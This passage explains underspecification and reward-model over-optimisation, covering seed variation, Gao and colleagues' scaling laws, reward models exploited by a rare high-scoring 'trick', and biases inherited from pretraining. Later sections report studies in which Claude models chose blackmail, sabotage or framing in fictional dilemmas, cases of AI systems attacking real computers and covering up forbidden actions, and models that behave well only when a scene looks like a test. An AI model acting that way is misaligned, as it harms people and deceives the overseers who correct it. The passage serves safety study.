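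They also trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, and 30 copies of a larger classifier, Big Transfer, that differed only in their final stage of training. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
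| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Unsurprisingly, accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do well on corrupted ones, because the copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images. Big Transfer learned from far more photographs, which raised its average accuracy under every shift but did not make its copies behave alike.

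The problem also affects language models and linear models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the versions' gender-occupation associations and American employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers also tested 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data. The models' accuracy for British patients was only weakly related to their accuracy for other patients, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

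Researchers in 2026 found similar ambiguity in post-training, where much of the outcome depends on the starting model rather than the random seed.

### A reward model as a surrogate

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model gives each response a score, and the developer trains it by minimising the log loss of the probability

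Pr(y is preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of y − score of y′)))

The developer then uses these scores to choose among responses in best-of-n sampling or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Either way, the reward model is a surrogate for what people want, fitted to responses from the original language model. Its error on held-out comparisons is an average over those responses, but optimisation concentrates on the highest-scoring ones, including many whose scores are too high.

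Suppose that a response's score is its true reward plus independent noise, and that the reward and the noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) then gives an expected true reward of half the score. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, so the same reward model's average overestimate more than doubles.

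With this kind of noise, the true reward still rises with n, but it can fall if the reward model has a rare flaw. Suppose the scores are now exactly right, except that one response in 1,000 gets the highest possible score through a trick, although its true reward is −5.

| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking the trick | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
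| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

Only 0.2% of random pairs contain the trick, so this reward model would be right on at least 99.8% of held-out comparisons.

### How the true reward rises and falls

To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the pairs, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

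Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised model from the original. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The gold reward followed these curves, where α and β depend on the reward model:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small values of d.

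Independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the gold reward eventually fell. Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

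Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If the optimised model may diverge from the original by at most K nats, its average gain in true reward is at most

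σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from K comes from the same inequality as the mutual-information bound. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the learner can at best pick the highest of about 2pM normal variables.

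Some sets of comparisons achieve this gain up to a constant factor. For these sets, however, each response's score is its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore explains why the gain is limited, but not why the true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. These results rule out growth like √M but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. Tests with larger reward models favoured √(ln M).

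### Biases from the starting model

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer, so its scores also depend on what it learned before it saw any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained both a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Llama-based model's top answer was a form of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based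 model's was a form of "Love".

The same difference appears in the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words. To test whether training on comparisons would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to overcome most of it, and even that many did not close the gap between these models and ones built on Qwen, a third model family.

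Underspecification is a natural explanation. Comparisons of ordinary responses only weakly constrain the scores of one-word answers, so those scores can stay close to where they started. Similarly, gradient descent in linear regression leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that the training inputs do not involve. The experiment measured reward scores, not the behaviour of language models trained to raise them, and single words are an unusual kind of response. But the difference was systematic, appearing in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma language models that Christian and colleagues compared and usually growing with model size.

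### How training for good behaviour carries over

Developers who train a model to behave well in some situations hope that it will behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

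They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had also used dilemmas of this kind to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never chose blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training data, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

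The training criterion does not distinguish a general concern for ethics from a narrow habit of refusing when a scene looks like a test, since either could produce good behaviour in these dilemmas. Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful, because a low score no longer shows how the model behaves elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to a gap in the training data. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, whereas in the dilemmas the AI acts on its own. They think the model falls back on patterns from pretraining in unfamiliar settings, including stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

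In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on one well-defined failure at a time and had several benchmarks for it, which may explain much of the difference from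 Anthropic's experience. A fix that works on new tests of the same failure may not prevent other kinds of misbehaviour.

### What the remedies cost and how far they help

**Broader data.** Kutasov and colleagues found that the most efficient training data were conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on them also did best in the audit. Much of the work goes into making the answers good. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than without the training, so the unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. In another experiment, training on documents about these principles and stories about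 well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Removing bad examples takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a model picks up when it learns from another model's answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed a tendency to blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not.

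**Penalties for moving far from the starting model.** A penalty on the KL divergence is easy to compute, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and did not improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Behaviour can also change a lot within a small divergence. For example, raising the frequency of a trick from one in 1,000 responses to half of all responses takes only 2.8 nats. The right limit also depends on the amount of data. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates.

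**Reward ensembles.** Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors they do not share, but requires training and running all of them. In the earlier example with normal noise, averaging four models with independent noise raises the true reward of the best of 1,000 responses from 2.29 to 2.90. If half of each model's noise variance is common to all four, the figure is 2.54, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.65. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. The results of Christian and colleagues suggest that the starting model is one source of shared error, since reward models trained from the same one have similar biases. An ensemble built on several model families should avoid some of this shared error.

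More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, quadrupling the data clearly helped, but making four passes through the same data did not. If the highest achievable gain is proportional to √(ln M) for M comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 40%, and doubling the number again adds less than 3%.

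These figures are for responses from the original language model. Labels for the optimised model's responses could be far more informative. In the example with the trick, there is only a 10% chance that any of 100 responses from the original model uses it, while about 63 of 100 responses would use it if each were chosen as the best of 1,000. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting labels adaptively in this way to future work. For classification, Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight a small number of labels from the new distribution against many from the old one, depending on the two sample sizes, the complexity of the class and how far the inputs have shifted. With a learned reward, developers would have to keep collecting new labels, because each round of optimisation changes the outputs again.
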